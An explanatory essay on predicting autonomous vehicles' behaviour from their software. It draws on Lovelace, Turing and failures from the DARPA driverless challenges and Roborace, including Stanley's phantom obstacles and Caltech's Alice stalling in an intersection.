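# Can the behaviour of a complex autonomous system be predicted from its programming?

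## What does it mean to predict a vehicle's behaviour from its program?

A self-driving vehicle is a car or truck driven by computers. They read the sensors, estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, choose a path, and control the steering, throttle and brakes. Since people wrote the software that does this, it is natural to think that anyone with the program could predict what the vehicle will do. Computer scientists and philosophers were debating that idea long before such vehicles existed. It matters now because people have to approve a vehicle before it has met most of the situations it will meet.

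Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, called it a "sorely outdated" misconception that robots do only what their programmers told them to do. They traced the belief to a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs of millions of lines, and no member knows the whole program. Parts of it may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested, so no individual can predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty". They added that growing complexity may produce emergent behaviours, and that robots which learn from experience are even harder to predict. Their *Robots in War* (2009) repeats the passage almost word for word.

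The reasons are plausible, but the report gives little evidence for them. It cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil on emergent behaviour and Isaac Asimov's fiction on the trouble that simple rules can cause. A nearby passage lists real failures, including a South African robotic cannon that killed nine soldiers in October 2007, but it doesn't explain what caused them, so they don't show that interactions inside a program were to blame. "Absolute certainty" is also a very high standard. Engineers rarely have it about anything, and a vehicle's makers could lack it and still know a good deal about what the vehicle would do.

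### From the sensor to the wheels and back

The classic design splits the driving among several programs, called modules. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011), a paper from the group behind Stanford University's vehicle Junior, lists perception, localisation, planning and control among the systems that have to work together in real time. *Toward Robotic Cars*, a review of the technology in Junior and its predecessor Stanley, describes what each module does. Stanley's software had about two dozen modules. In 2005 the vehicle won a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

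Suppose Stanley is driving down a desert track and one of the lasers on its roof measures the distance to the ground some 25 metres ahead. To turn that distance into a point in the world, the software needs the vehicle's position and tilt, which it estimates by combining satellite positioning, wheel rotation and inertial sensors. The perception software then adds the point to a three-dimensional cloud of earlier points and looks for vertical steps. Where the probability of an obstacle passes a threshold, it marks that patch of the map as occupied.

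Localisation meanwhile corrects the position estimate, which can be wrong by a metre or more. In Stanley, it shifts the estimate sideways until the road's centre line on the map falls in the middle of the drivable corridor detected by the lasers. Planning then generates candidate paths, which differ in how far and how quickly the vehicle moves sideways, and picks the one that best combines a low risk of collision with a position near the middle of the road. Control turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The vehicle reacts to new sensor data in about 300 milliseconds.

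The wheels turn, the vehicle moves and pitches, and the lasers now sweep a strip of ground they would have missed if the planner had picked another path. The vehicle's actions change what it senses next, and so what it does next, in a closed loop. Unlike a payroll program, which has no influence on its inputs, a vehicle partly determines its own, so nobody can list the inputs first and then work through the program to predict what the vehicle will do. A small error early in a drive can also lead the vehicle to a place where the later readings are quite different.

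Each module has a specification, a statement of what it must do. The perception module's might require it to mark every step higher than 15 centimetres and nothing else. A module can meet its specification only if certain assumptions about the other modules or the world are true. Here, one assumption is that the estimate of the vehicle's tilt is correct.

For Stanley, an error of half a degree in the estimated tilt moves a laser point 26 metres away up or down by about 23 centimetres. A height difference of 15 centimetres counted as an obstacle, so flat ground could appear on the map as something to avoid. The planner, working correctly, would then steer around it and take the vehicle off a good road. When the developers tried this simple height comparison on terrain they knew to be drivable, it wrongly marked 12.6 per cent as obstacle. They replaced it with a test that allows for errors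 in the estimated position and tilt.

Driving off a clear road for this reason is an example of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that arises from the interaction of its modules, though nobody wrote any of them to produce it. Lin and colleagues define the term a little differently, as behaviour "not programmed but arising out of sheer complexity". An engineer can investigate interactions, whereas "sheer complexity" seems only to name the difficulty. Stanley's phantom obstacles needed only a laser, a slightly wrong angle and a planner that avoided obstacles, and anyone who had thought to do the trigonometry could have foreseen them. Formal theories of emergence have stricter requirements, but in the everyday engineering sense a behaviour can be both emergent and predictable.

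### Four meanings of "predict"

People who disagree about whether a vehicle is predictable often want different things. One may want to know exactly where the vehicle will be and how fast it will be going at each moment. Another may want to know whether a property always holds, such as that the vehicle never hits a stationary object. An insurer may care only about frequency, such as the number of collisions per million miles. An investigator wants an explanation after the event that traces the chain of causes from the recorded data to the crash. Such an explanation is a prediction only in a weak sense because it comes too late for that crash, but engineers can use it to anticipate what will happen when the same conditions recur.

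A braking vehicle shows how far these can come apart. Let it travel at speed *v*, let *t* be the time between the sensor reading and the start of braking, and let *a* be the rate at which the brakes slow it. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

*Toward Robotic Cars* gives *t* as about 0.3 seconds and the range of Stanley's lasers as about 26 metres. The remaining unknown is the grip of the surface. Suppose, for illustration, that it allows a deceleration of anything from 4 metres per second squared on loose gravel to 8 on firm, dry ground.

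At 25 miles per hour, the vehicle stops in about 11 metres on the best surface and 19 on the worst. Without a measurement of the grip, nobody can predict exactly where in those 8 metres it will stop. But on every surface in the range, it will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle that the lasers have just detected at 26 metres, because even the longest stopping distance is only about 19 metres. Proving this doesn't require knowing what else the vehicle might do that day.

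At 40 miles per hour the same vehicle needs 25 metres to stop on the best surface and 45 on the worst. The property now holds only where the surface allows a deceleration of at least about 7.7 metres per second squared. A survey could measure what share of the track has that much grip, but this would not be enough to predict what happens at the next rock. If the vehicle then hits a rock, the recorded data might show a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which means a stopping distance of 37 metres. That explains the collision completely, but nobody could have derived it from the program beforehand, because the program did not contain the grip of that patch of ground.

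Stanley reached almost 40 miles per hour, a speed at which it needed to see further than its lasers could, so its developers added a camera. Ten times a second, the software learned the colour and texture of the small area just ahead that the lasers had found drivable, then looked for similar ground further away. The camera extended the range at which Stanley could detect obstacles by up to 200 metres. It also made the vehicle's behaviour harder to predict from its program, because what counted as drivable depended on the ground Stanley had just been steering towards.

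Even the guarantee at 25 miles per hour holds only if the lasers detect the obstacle at their full range, the grip never falls below 4, and the reaction never takes longer than 0.3 seconds. The last assumption may not hold, because a guarantee needs a worst-case figure and the published one is approximate. Stanley's modules also ran asynchronously, each at its own pace, so the timing could vary. Such variation is one source of nondeterminism, which means that the same program with the same inputs can behave differently from run to run.

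### Lovelace, Turing and the meaning of surprise

A famous forerunner of the belief that Lin and colleagues call outdated appears in Ada Lovelace's notes from the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She did not claim that a computer cannot surprise its programmer, though readers have often taken her to mean this. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had already worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations to go through, so a person could give the orders without knowing the result.

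The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the stronger reading, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He explained that he would work out what to expect in a hurry, assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, and forget the assumption by the time of the experiment. He thought the stronger reading rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the idea that once we have a fact in mind, we have all its consequences in mind too. A program is a large collection of facts, and its behaviour is among their consequences. Stanley's developers knew the laser's geometry and the planner's rules, but someone still had to work out that these led to the phantom obstacles.

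Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but its output is false. The phantom obstacle was an error of conclusion, since no part had broken.

In another of his examples, Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. The challenge concerns prediction from observation, and a patient person who had the program could have calculated any reply. Still, the example does not fit well with the history that Lin and colleagues give, in which unpredictability arrived with big teams and millions of lines of code. Neither does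 the date at which critics began to object to the idea that computers can do only what they are programmed to do. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, was already calling this a false belief, on the ground that a strict grammar constrains how a programmer writes but leaves open what the programmer expresses.

### What people have concluded

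Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, defended the opposite view in 1960. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose warnings about intelligent machines are recounted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes Samuel as insisting that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. If he is right, the program fixes the machine's behaviour, and people are surprised by it only because of something they don't know.

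Much of this is hard to deny, and Turing practically concedes it in his story about the voltages. But a vehicle also receives input that its programmer did not supply, because its sensors constantly pick up gravel, dust and other drivers. And attributing surprise to ignorance doesn't help much with prediction unless someone can remove that ignorance with reasonable effort before the vehicle drives.

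Some engineers would therefore stop reasoning from the text and run the whole vehicle, on a track or in simulation. The advantage is that nobody has to think of the phantom obstacle first. But it still has to appear in the runs, and it never would in a simulator that gave the planner a perfect estimate of the vehicle's tilt. A more modest position is that we can predict only how often a behaviour will occur. That may be enough for an insurer, but the frequency depends on the conditions, so a rate measured on firm ground is little guide to the rate on gravel.

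The remaining answer is that designers can guarantee limits on what a vehicle does without predicting the rest of its behaviour. In the braking example, a rule that keeps the speed just under 30 miles per hour ensures a stop within 26 metres on every surface considered, whatever path the planner chooses. For safety, this looks like the most promising of the four answers, but it is also the narrowest. The rule covers stationary obstacles at the edge of the lasers' range. It does not guarantee a stop in time if a car pulls out 10 metres ahead. A vehicle could also follow the rule and never finish its journey because it stopped for every phantom obstacle.

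## What happened in the driverless vehicle competitions?

DARPA held contests for full-sized driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. These came close to a fair test of prediction, because each team had to settle on a program and then let the vehicle run without intervening. In ordinary testing, a safety driver takes over when something goes wrong and the developers then change the code, so it is hard to tell later what they had expected the old version to do. Teams rarely published forecasts, but every team that sent a vehicle to the start had spent months trying to predict what its program would do on a route the vehicle had not driven.

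*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo et al., 2006), an account of the winning vehicle, describes the rules of the 2005 competition. DARPA kept the course secret until two hours before the start, when it gave each team a disc containing 2,935 points of longitude and latitude, the width of the permitted corridor (3 to 30 metres) and speed limits of 5 to 50 miles per hour. Teams could not intervene after their vehicles had started.

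The organisers made some things easier. Vehicles set off five minutes apart, and when a fast one caught up with a slow one, officials stopped the slow one so that the other could pass it like any stationary obstacle. DARPA had also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically complete the course, so the main uncertainty was the driving software.

### Results

The figures below come from Thrun and colleagues; *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014), about a German entrant in 2007; and *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008), whose authors included engineers at Ford.

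| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mojave Desert | Mojave Desert | Streets of a mock city in Victorville, California |
| Length of course | 142 miles | 132 miles | 60 miles |
| Teams that entered | 107 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 (best distance 7.4 miles) | 5 | 6 |

The 2007 contest added moving traffic. Its qualifying courses tested merging, driving long routes past stationary obstacles, and handling intersections and blocked roads. Teams had a map of the road network, but they did not know where the obstacles and other vehicles would be. Caltech's vehicle, Alice, stranded itself in an intersection, and some vehicles collided with each other. Six finished, though McBride and colleagues mention a few instances of "helpful human intervention", so a finish in 2007 is slightly weaker evidence than one in 2005.

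The number of finishers rose from zero to five in less than 19 months. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* notes that four of the five finished in under seven and a half hours. Stanley took 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 19 miles per hour.

The vehicle's makers had good reason to be confident. The average distance between failures that forced a human driver to take over rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without any such failure, including a single run of 200 miles, which was longer than the race. By then the team had stopped changing the software.

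In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest stretch of the course, the corridor on DARPA's disc lined up poorly with the actual road. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving along the centre would have been fatal in many places. They could not have predicted the 66 centimetres, since they didn't have the route until that morning. But they had designed Stanley to stay on whatever drivable ground its sensors found, and the prediction that it would do so proved correct in the pass.

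### Stanley's phantom obstacles

Even Stanley, the winning vehicle, malfunctioned early in the race, when the stream of data from its lasers stalled repeatedly for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds at a time. Thrun and colleagues counted 17 stalls, nearly all between miles 22 and 35, but their account of the race doesn't explain why most occurred there.

Even a short gap in the data could cause errors, because Stanley's asynchronous modules relied on time stamps to fit their data together. The stalls made the time stamps inaccurate, so the software combined a distance measured in one place with the vehicle's position and tilt in another. At 25 miles per hour, a vehicle travels between 3 and 12 metres during a stall of that length.

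Phantom obstacles appeared on the map, and in four cases Stanley swerved noticeably to avoid them. One swerve took it briefly onto the earth bank beside the road, and another happened on an open lake bed.

The test the developers used to prevent phantom obstacles evidently did not account for scans with the wrong timestamp. They had foreseen that sensors might stall and had written a module to restart failed components, but restarting a sensor does not correct a scan already added to the map with the wrong timestamp.

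None of this endangered the vehicle, because the bank was drivable, and the main effect was some lost time. The team counted a failure only when a human driver would have had to take over, so it did not count these incidents. Someone who knew only the distance between failures would have concluded that Stanley behaved perfectly that day.

### Caltech's Alice in 2005

Alice, Caltech's converted van, also ran into trouble because of its position estimate, and fared worse. *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation* (Cremean, 2006), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, reconstructs the failure almost minute by minute. Before the contest, Alice had driven itself more than 300 miles in the desert, but never more than about 25 without interruption.

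Alice had already behaved unexpectedly during development. Its planner computed a path, and a separate module corrected the vehicle's deviations from it. When the planner began each new path at the vehicle's current position, Alice swung from side to side and eventually drove off the road, even on straight stretches. Each module looks sensible on its own, but together they formed two feedback loops that could disturb each other. Cremean asks how much of the effect came from delays, the planning rate and errors in the model of the vehicle, and whether a simulation could reproduce it.

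A different combination spoiled Alice's first qualifying run. In a tunnel, the vehicle's position estimate drifted outside the permitted corridor. The software was programmed to reverse when the vehicle left the corridor, so Alice, which was still inside, reversed several times until it actually left, and DARPA stopped the run. The team then changed the position estimator to correct its drift whenever the vehicle stood still. Alice completed its other three runs, with frequent stops.

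Two of Alice's mid-range lasers failed about four minutes into the race, and the software could not reset them. Alice drove for another 26 minutes with its long-range and short-range lasers. It then passed under high-voltage power lines, which disturbed its satellite reception, so its position estimate came to depend heavily on inertial sensors, which drift.

About a minute later Alice reached a stretch lined with concrete barriers. The new satellite readings differed so much from the estimated position that the software stopped the vehicle to correct the estimate. It shifted the estimate by about 4 metres and cleared the map so that no smeared obstacles would remain. But the satellite receiver was reporting large errors, so the estimator gave its readings little weight and converged slowly. After a few seconds the software wrongly treated the correction as complete, and Alice set off again.

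Alice was now driving about eight degrees west of south, but its software estimated that it was heading roughly due south, straight down the corridor. An error of eight degrees shifts an object 30 metres ahead by about 4 metres. The long-range lasers therefore put the barriers in the wrong place on the map, and Alice sped up to between 10 and 15 miles per hour. Its short-range lasers detected the barrier only when the van was almost on top of it. Alice hit the barrier 32 minutes into the race, at about 14 miles per hour. After it stopped, the software corrected the estimated position by roughly another 9.5 metres, bringing the estimate close to the van's true position.

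Alice, the van, had a supervisory module to catch such problems. The module checked the other modules' assumptions and could respond to five categories of fault, but it could not detect that the position estimate was wrong because the estimator had given it high confidence. Stopping to correct the drift had helped Alice through qualifying, but this time the van cleared its map while its position estimate was still wrong.

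Cremean thinks the vehicle might not have crashed if its mid-range lasers had been working, or if it had driven more slowly while its position was uncertain. Another laser, on the bumper, could also have helped, but the software used its data only to find the edges of the road.

He calls the failure "pathological", and it's hard to imagine anyone predicting this exact sequence. But the individual problems were more ordinary. The team knew that a laser could fail, that satellite reception could be poor and that the estimate drifted, and had prepared a response to each, but not to all three within half an hour.

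### H1ghlander's engine

Carnegie Mellon University entered two converted Humvees in 2005, and one, H1ghlander, was leading when its engine began to falter. IEEE Spectrum's *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery* quotes the team's logs from the days after the race. H1ghlander had failed to reach requested speeds above 20 miles per hour even on long, level roads, and on some climbs it had apparently stopped, rolled backwards and started again. The team estimated that these problems lost H1ghlander over 40 minutes. It found nothing wrong with the fuel, oil, transmission fluid or electrical system.

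Members of the team found the explanation by accident in 2017, while cleaning the old vehicle for an anniversary. Spencer Spiker, who had led its operations, leaned his knee against the running engine, and it began to stall. His knee was pressing on a small filter between the engine's control unit and the fuel injectors. A touch reduced the engine's power, and a firm push stopped it.

This fits the symptoms well, although a part that malfunctions twelve years later may not have been in the same condition in 2005. Several team members suspect that the damage happened on 19 September 2005, less than three weeks before the race. At the end of a 140-mile autonomous test that day, H1ghlander strayed off the path, went up a slope and rolled over.

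Nobody could have found a damaged filter by reading the driving software. The software could request more speed, but it could not make a faulty engine deliver it. If the suspicion about the accident is correct, though, the hardware fault was a delayed result of something the vehicle had done while driving itself.

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later called Stanley's win "a complete act of randomness". That may be a fair description of which vehicle came first, but not of which vehicles finished. The Daily Princetonian (2005) lists both of Carnegie Mellon's Humvees among the vehicles that completed the course, including H1ghlander, despite its bad engine.

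### Roborace

Racing series later held similar competitions on closed circuits. In Roborace, every team ran its own software on the same model of car, the DevBot 2.0, so the teams differed mostly in their programs. The Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League have also had teams run their own software on a standard car.

At a Roborace event at the Thruxton circuit in October 2020, the SIT Acronis Autonomous team's car left the starting line, turned hard right and drove into a concrete wall. The team principal told broadcasters that the cause was not immediately clear. The Next Web (2020) reported that a Reddit user who claimed to be one of the team's engineers then offered an explanation.

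According to that comment, which The Drive quotes, the failure happened well before the crash, on the initialisation lap, when a human drives the car to the starting line. The steering signal became NaN ("not a number"), which a computer stores when a calculation has no valid numerical result, such as zero divided by zero. Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020) adds that one of the modules had sent out this value, and that the team had never seen this happen in testing.

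According to Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off*, the car's software then converted the NaN into an ordinary but very large number, and the steering locked at its right-hand limit. The bad value did no visible harm while a human was driving, but it took effect when the computer was given permission to drive, because the acceleration command was normal.

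One module produced a bad value and another accepted it, so a check between the two would have kept the car on the grid. But a test that only rejected steering angles greater than the maximum would have let the bad value, NaN, through, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false.

At the same event, another team's car, entered by Autonomous Racing Graz, got lost on the track because of what Autoblog (2020) called positioning issues, and its race ended early. MotorBiscuit reported that the SIT car finished second on its next outing, and the engineer said it had driven excellently.

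### Sorting the failures by cause

Three more failures should be counted, though less is known about them. Caltech's 2004 entry, a truck called Bob, covered about 1.3 miles before it got tangled in barbed wire, according to Caltech. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) describes a motorcycle that fell over two seconds after its builder, Anthony Levandowski, let go of it, because he had forgotten to switch on the stabiliser. The motorcycle was GhostRider, which his team had built for the 2004 contest, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Daily Princetonian reported that Princeton University's car, Prospect 11, malfunctioned 10 miles into the 2005 race.

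The table also includes a failure from Alice's desert testing, when the van crashed into a low rocky wall, burst a tyre and split a wheel rim. Cremean attributes the crash mainly to poor altitude estimates as the van came over large hills.

| Main cause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in one module | Alice's altitude estimate; the Graz car's positioning | 2 |
| An interaction between modules | Stanley's phantom obstacles; Alice's swinging from side to side, its reversing after the tunnel and its crash in the race; the SIT car's steering | 5 |
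| Hardware | H1ghlander's engine | 1 |
| An unforeseen environment | Bob and the barbed wire | 1 |
| A mistake by the crew | GhostRider's stabiliser | 1 |
| Unknown | Prospect 11 | 1 |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Alice's crash in the race could be listed under hardware, because of the lasers, or under the environment, because of the power lines. But Alice drove for 26 minutes without those lasers, so their failure alone did not stop it, and the power lines contributed to the crash through their effect on an estimate that other modules relied on. The Graz car is in the first row only because the fault appeared in its positioning, but an interaction may have caused that fault. Bob's entry is just as provisional. The fence was certainly outside the program, but the lasers may have missed the wire, or the software may have detected it and failed to stop the car.

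The interactions could occur even in a simple design. Data in Stanley flowed in one direction, from the sensors to the actuators. The designers of Caroline, the German vehicle in the 2007 contest, also chose a linear flow "without major signal loops", so that groups at several institutes could develop their modules with little interference. In a one-way chain, an error near the start can still pass through every later module, as the wrong time stamps did in Stanley. The vehicle's movement also changes what its sensors detect next, so the software's outputs affect its later inputs even if the software itself contains no loop.

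The table does not establish that about half of all failures come from interactions. Three of the five cases in that row concern Alice, and all three come from one thesis, whose author had the vehicle's logs and a reason to trace each failure to its source. Without Alice, interactions account for two cases out of seven. Newspaper reports of a malfunction don't include enough detail to identify an interaction, even if there was one. The table also covers only two of the 18 vehicles that failed to finish in 2005.

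The reports also come mostly from the people who built the vehicles. They knew the most about what went wrong, but they had reasons to blame an unlucky chain of events rather than a careless design. The account of the SIT car is based on an online comment by someone whose identity The Next Web did not vouch for. Still, Cremean's account of Alice and the Stanford team's account of Stanley are detailed enough to establish that interactions of this kind happen, sometimes after hundreds of miles of testing.

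McBride and colleagues tried a cruder kind of prediction, which ignores causes altogether. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of covering *x* miles without one is

*P* = exp(−*rx*)

After its longer test runs, the Ford engineers' 2005 team felt that its vehicle could go about 100 miles between significant failures, so *r* was about 0.01 failures per mile. This gives a 27 per cent chance of finishing a 132-mile course. In the 2005 race, 5 of the 23 vehicles finished, or 22 per cent. From the results, McBride and colleagues calculated a rate for the whole field of 0.012 failures per mile in 2005 and 0.010 in 2007.

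They warn against reading much into the agreement, and the numbers are small. If two more vehicles had finished in 2005, the rate would have been 0.009, and with two fewer it would have been 0.015. The rate is also an average across vehicles that differed greatly. A vehicle that failed once every 100 miles on average would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of driving 418 miles without a failure. Stanley did this before qualifying, so it was almost certainly much more reliable than that, at least on its test routes. Faults also do not occur at the constant rate that the formula assumes, since nearly all of Stanley's stalls happened within the same 13 miles.

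## How did one vehicle's modules combine to strand it in an intersection?

Alice, the Caltech van that hit a barrier in the 2005 race, failed to reach the final in 2007. At the qualifying event, it kept stopping and starting in the middle of an intersection and nearly caused a collision. None of its parts had broken. Team members later traced the behaviour to three rules in the software and published enough detail for an outsider to repeat much of their reasoning.

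### The van and the test

Alice's equipment included 10 cameras, eight laser scanners, two radars and 25 processors, according to *Safety-Critical Systems* (Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2013). Its software consisted of 48 programs with more than 100 threads (sequences of instructions) running concurrently. Fifty students and researchers spent 15 months writing, debugging and test-driving it. They tested each component separately, against "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the other components and the physical surroundings.

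*Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, describes the chain of modules that drove the van. A mission planner chose the roads. A traffic planner applied the traffic rules and kept track of whose turn it was at an intersection. A path planner produced a path, and a path follower computed the steering and acceleration needed to stay on it. The last program, Gcdrive, checked these commands and sent them to the actuators. According to the thesis, the team designed all this by hand in an ad hoc way and checked it only through simulations and tests.

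The qualifying event had three test areas, and each vehicle got two attempts at each. In Area A, 10 to 12 human-driven cars circled a figure-of-eight road. Each vehicle had to stop completely at a T-junction and then merge into this traffic, which had the right of way. It then had to circle one of the loops for 30 minutes, turning left across the junctions.

Alice completed Area B, which had no traffic, with minor errors. In Area C, the test of intersections and roadblocks, it handled the intersections and a U-turn correctly but ran out of time. Both of its runs in Area A were unsafe.

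### Three sensible rules

Turning the front wheels of a heavy van takes the most force when the van is barely moving. Gcdrive therefore limited how quickly the steering could move at low speeds. Linderoth, Soltesz and Murray (2008), in *Nonlinear Lateral Control Strategy for Nonholonomic Vehicles*, explain that the limit protected the steering motor's gearbox.

A second rule belonged to the path follower. Its reactive obstacle avoidance component could override the acceleration command and stop the van quickly if Alice was about to hit something or had strayed too far from the planned path. Straying was a reason to stop because the planner had checked only the path for obstacles, so a van that had left the path might be heading for one.

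The third rule was that after such a stop, the path follower reported a failure and the path planner computed a new path. This was also reasonable, since the old path was evidently not working and the van could not stay where it was.

Linderoth and colleagues write that they treated steering as a separate problem when designing the controller, relying on Alice's speed planning to keep the required steering movements within the limit on steering rate. But that limit became stricter as the van slowed. With a fixed limit, slowing down would always help, because the van would have more time to turn its wheels in a bend. If the permitted rate falls as fast as the required one, braking a van that has drifted off its path does not make the path any easier to follow.

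### Two trips round the loop

According to the team, Alice was accelerating from a low speed when the planner gave it a path with a sharp left turn. The steering limit kept the front wheels from turning fast enough, so the van went wide of the path. Reactive obstacle avoidance then braked the van. The planner computed a new path from the van's new position, but there was less room left, so the turn was sharper. The van was also moving more slowly, which made the steering limit stricter, and the van went wide again.

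Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, a technical report from 2009, set out a simple model of this. If *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles and *φ* is the angle of the front wheels, the van drives in a circle of radius

*r* = *L* / tan *φ*

To keep the mathematics manageable, the model replaces the limit on how quickly the wheels turn with a limit on how far they turn, which is proportional to the speed *v*:

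*φ* ≤ *δv*

The path follower's command grows with Alice's distance from the path and with the error in its heading. When Alice drifts wide, the command increases, but any increase beyond *δv* has no effect.

Linderoth and colleagues give *L* as 3.55 metres and the van's minimum turning radius as 7.35 metres. The technical report uses *δ* values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 radians for each metre per second of speed, and the example below uses the middle one. The speeds, the size of the first turn and the distance at which the brakes come on are illustrative.

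Suppose Alice has to turn left through 90 degrees into a new lane, and the planner produces an arc with a radius of 12 metres. The van moves off at an average of 2 metres per second. At that speed its front wheels can turn by at most 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so the tightest circle it can drive has a radius of 17.5 metres. After 6.3 metres the van is half a metre outside its path, and the brakes come on.

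Alice has now turned by 21 degrees and covered about half the distance to the middle of the new lane. To join that lane, the van now has to follow an arc with a radius of 9 metres. After braking, it averages only 1 metre per second, so its smallest turning radius has grown to 35 metres. This time it is half a metre off the path after travelling 3.5 metres.

| | First path | Second path | Third path |
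|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the planned turn | 12 m | 9 m | 4.7 m |
| Average speed | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | |
| Tightest turn at that speed | 17.5 m | 35 m | 7.35 m at any speed |
| Distance driven before braking | 6.3 m | 3.5 m | |
| Total angle turned by then | 21° | 26° | |

The third path would need a turning radius of 4.7 metres, which Alice cannot manage at any speed. The van is now 2.6 metres short of the middle of its new lane and still has 64 degrees to turn. It can only complete the turn by running wide or reversing. The calculation leaves out the distance Alice covers while braking and the delay of about 0.4 seconds before a command takes effect, both of which would leave less room. But Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe their limit on the steering angle as conservative, so the real van could probably steer somewhat more sharply than the model at the same speed.

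They also reproduced the stuttering in simulation. When the path of a sharp left turn met certain conditions on its shape, the simulated van finished the turn in 9.6 seconds. When the path violated them, the van repeatedly braked and replanned, and the run lasted 25.7 seconds. This is good evidence that the three rules are enough to cause the behaviour. But the team built the model afterwards to explain the incident, so the simulation cannot rule out that something else, such as a sensor error, made the stuttering worse on the day.

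### Which change would have broken the loop?

In the example, changing any one of the three rules would have kept Alice from getting stranded. Raising the steering limit *δ* from 0.1 to 0.15 would let Alice drive a circle of 11.5 metres at 2 metres per second. It would then follow the 12-metre turn without the brakes coming on. The change would also put more strain on the steering gear, which the limit was meant to protect.

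The team could also have stopped Alice from braking at low speeds when it strayed from its path, while still letting it brake for obstacles. Alice would then have run wide but kept accelerating, and the steering limit would have loosened as it sped up. This would be fine in an empty car park, but in Area A, running wide meant driving through an intersection with a dozen other cars around, on ground that the planner had not checked.

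Wongpiromsarn's thesis favours changing the planner to account for the controller's limits. This looks like the best of the three options because it prevents the van from leaving the path. However, Alice would need room to accelerate before turning. At *δ* = 0.1, it can follow a 12-metre turn only above about 2.9 metres per second (6.4 miles per hour), and it has to start from a complete stop. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, it needs just over 4 metres of fairly straight road before the turn. A planner that accounted for this could at least work out whether the intersection had enough room, and choose a different manoeuvre if it didn't.

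On ordinary roads, Alice's traffic planner could put the van in reverse when the path planner found no path free of obstacles. But this rule didn't cover a path that was free of obstacles and too sharp for the van to drive.

The technical report concludes that the software design "was not inherently flawed" and attributes the failure to an unfortunate choice of parameters. The planner can use sharper turns only if the brakes come on at higher speeds. The team had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speeds because, the report says, they had not quantified this trade-off. The report proves that, in its model of the van, the three rules can coexist if the values are suitable. Still, it seems generous to call this only a poor choice of numbers, since the team could have chosen good ones only by luck until someone had worked out how they depended on one another.

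### Why 300 miles of driving did not reveal it

Alice had driven itself for more than 300 miles before the event. The loop occurred only when a sharp turn, a low speed and a deviation large enough to trigger the brakes coincided. In the example, the van has no trouble with a 12-metre turn at 3 metres per second but gets stuck at 2. A test driver who watched Alice take a hundred left turns at 10 miles per hour would have seen no sign of the problem.

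Miles are also a poor measure of this kind of testing. A 90-degree turn with a radius of 12 metres is about 19 metres long. If Alice had made one such turn in every mile, the turns would have totalled about 3.5 of the 300 miles. Only those that began from a standstill would have tested the combination that mattered, so the 300 miles contained little evidence about merging from a stop.

In normal driving, Alice also followed its path too closely to trigger the brakes. Linderoth and colleagues recorded ten minutes of driving in which the van stayed within about 30 centimetres of the path, so a rule that brakes at half a metre would not have activated. The steering and the braking rule could therefore each pass their own tests without ever acting within the same few seconds.

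One calculation in their paper was close to a warning. In it, they gave the steering controller a circular path with a radius of 4 metres, tighter than the van could drive. The errors never settled to zero but kept repeating in a cycle. The calculation left out braking and replanning, and it assumed that the wheels could turn as quickly as the controller commanded. But it showed that the controller could not cope with a path the van was unable to drive.

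It is harder to say why simulation missed the problem, partly because the accounts disagree about how much the team ran. Mitra and colleagues mention "hours of extensive simulations", while the 2009 report and the thesis describe thousands of hours, although Wongpiromsarn wrote or co-wrote all three. The number of hours probably matters less than what the team simulated. The team would not have found the loop in a thousand hours of simulation without a sharp left turn from a standstill, or with a simulator that left out the steering limit. Once the team knew which turn to try, they reproduced the fault in a run of less than half a minute.

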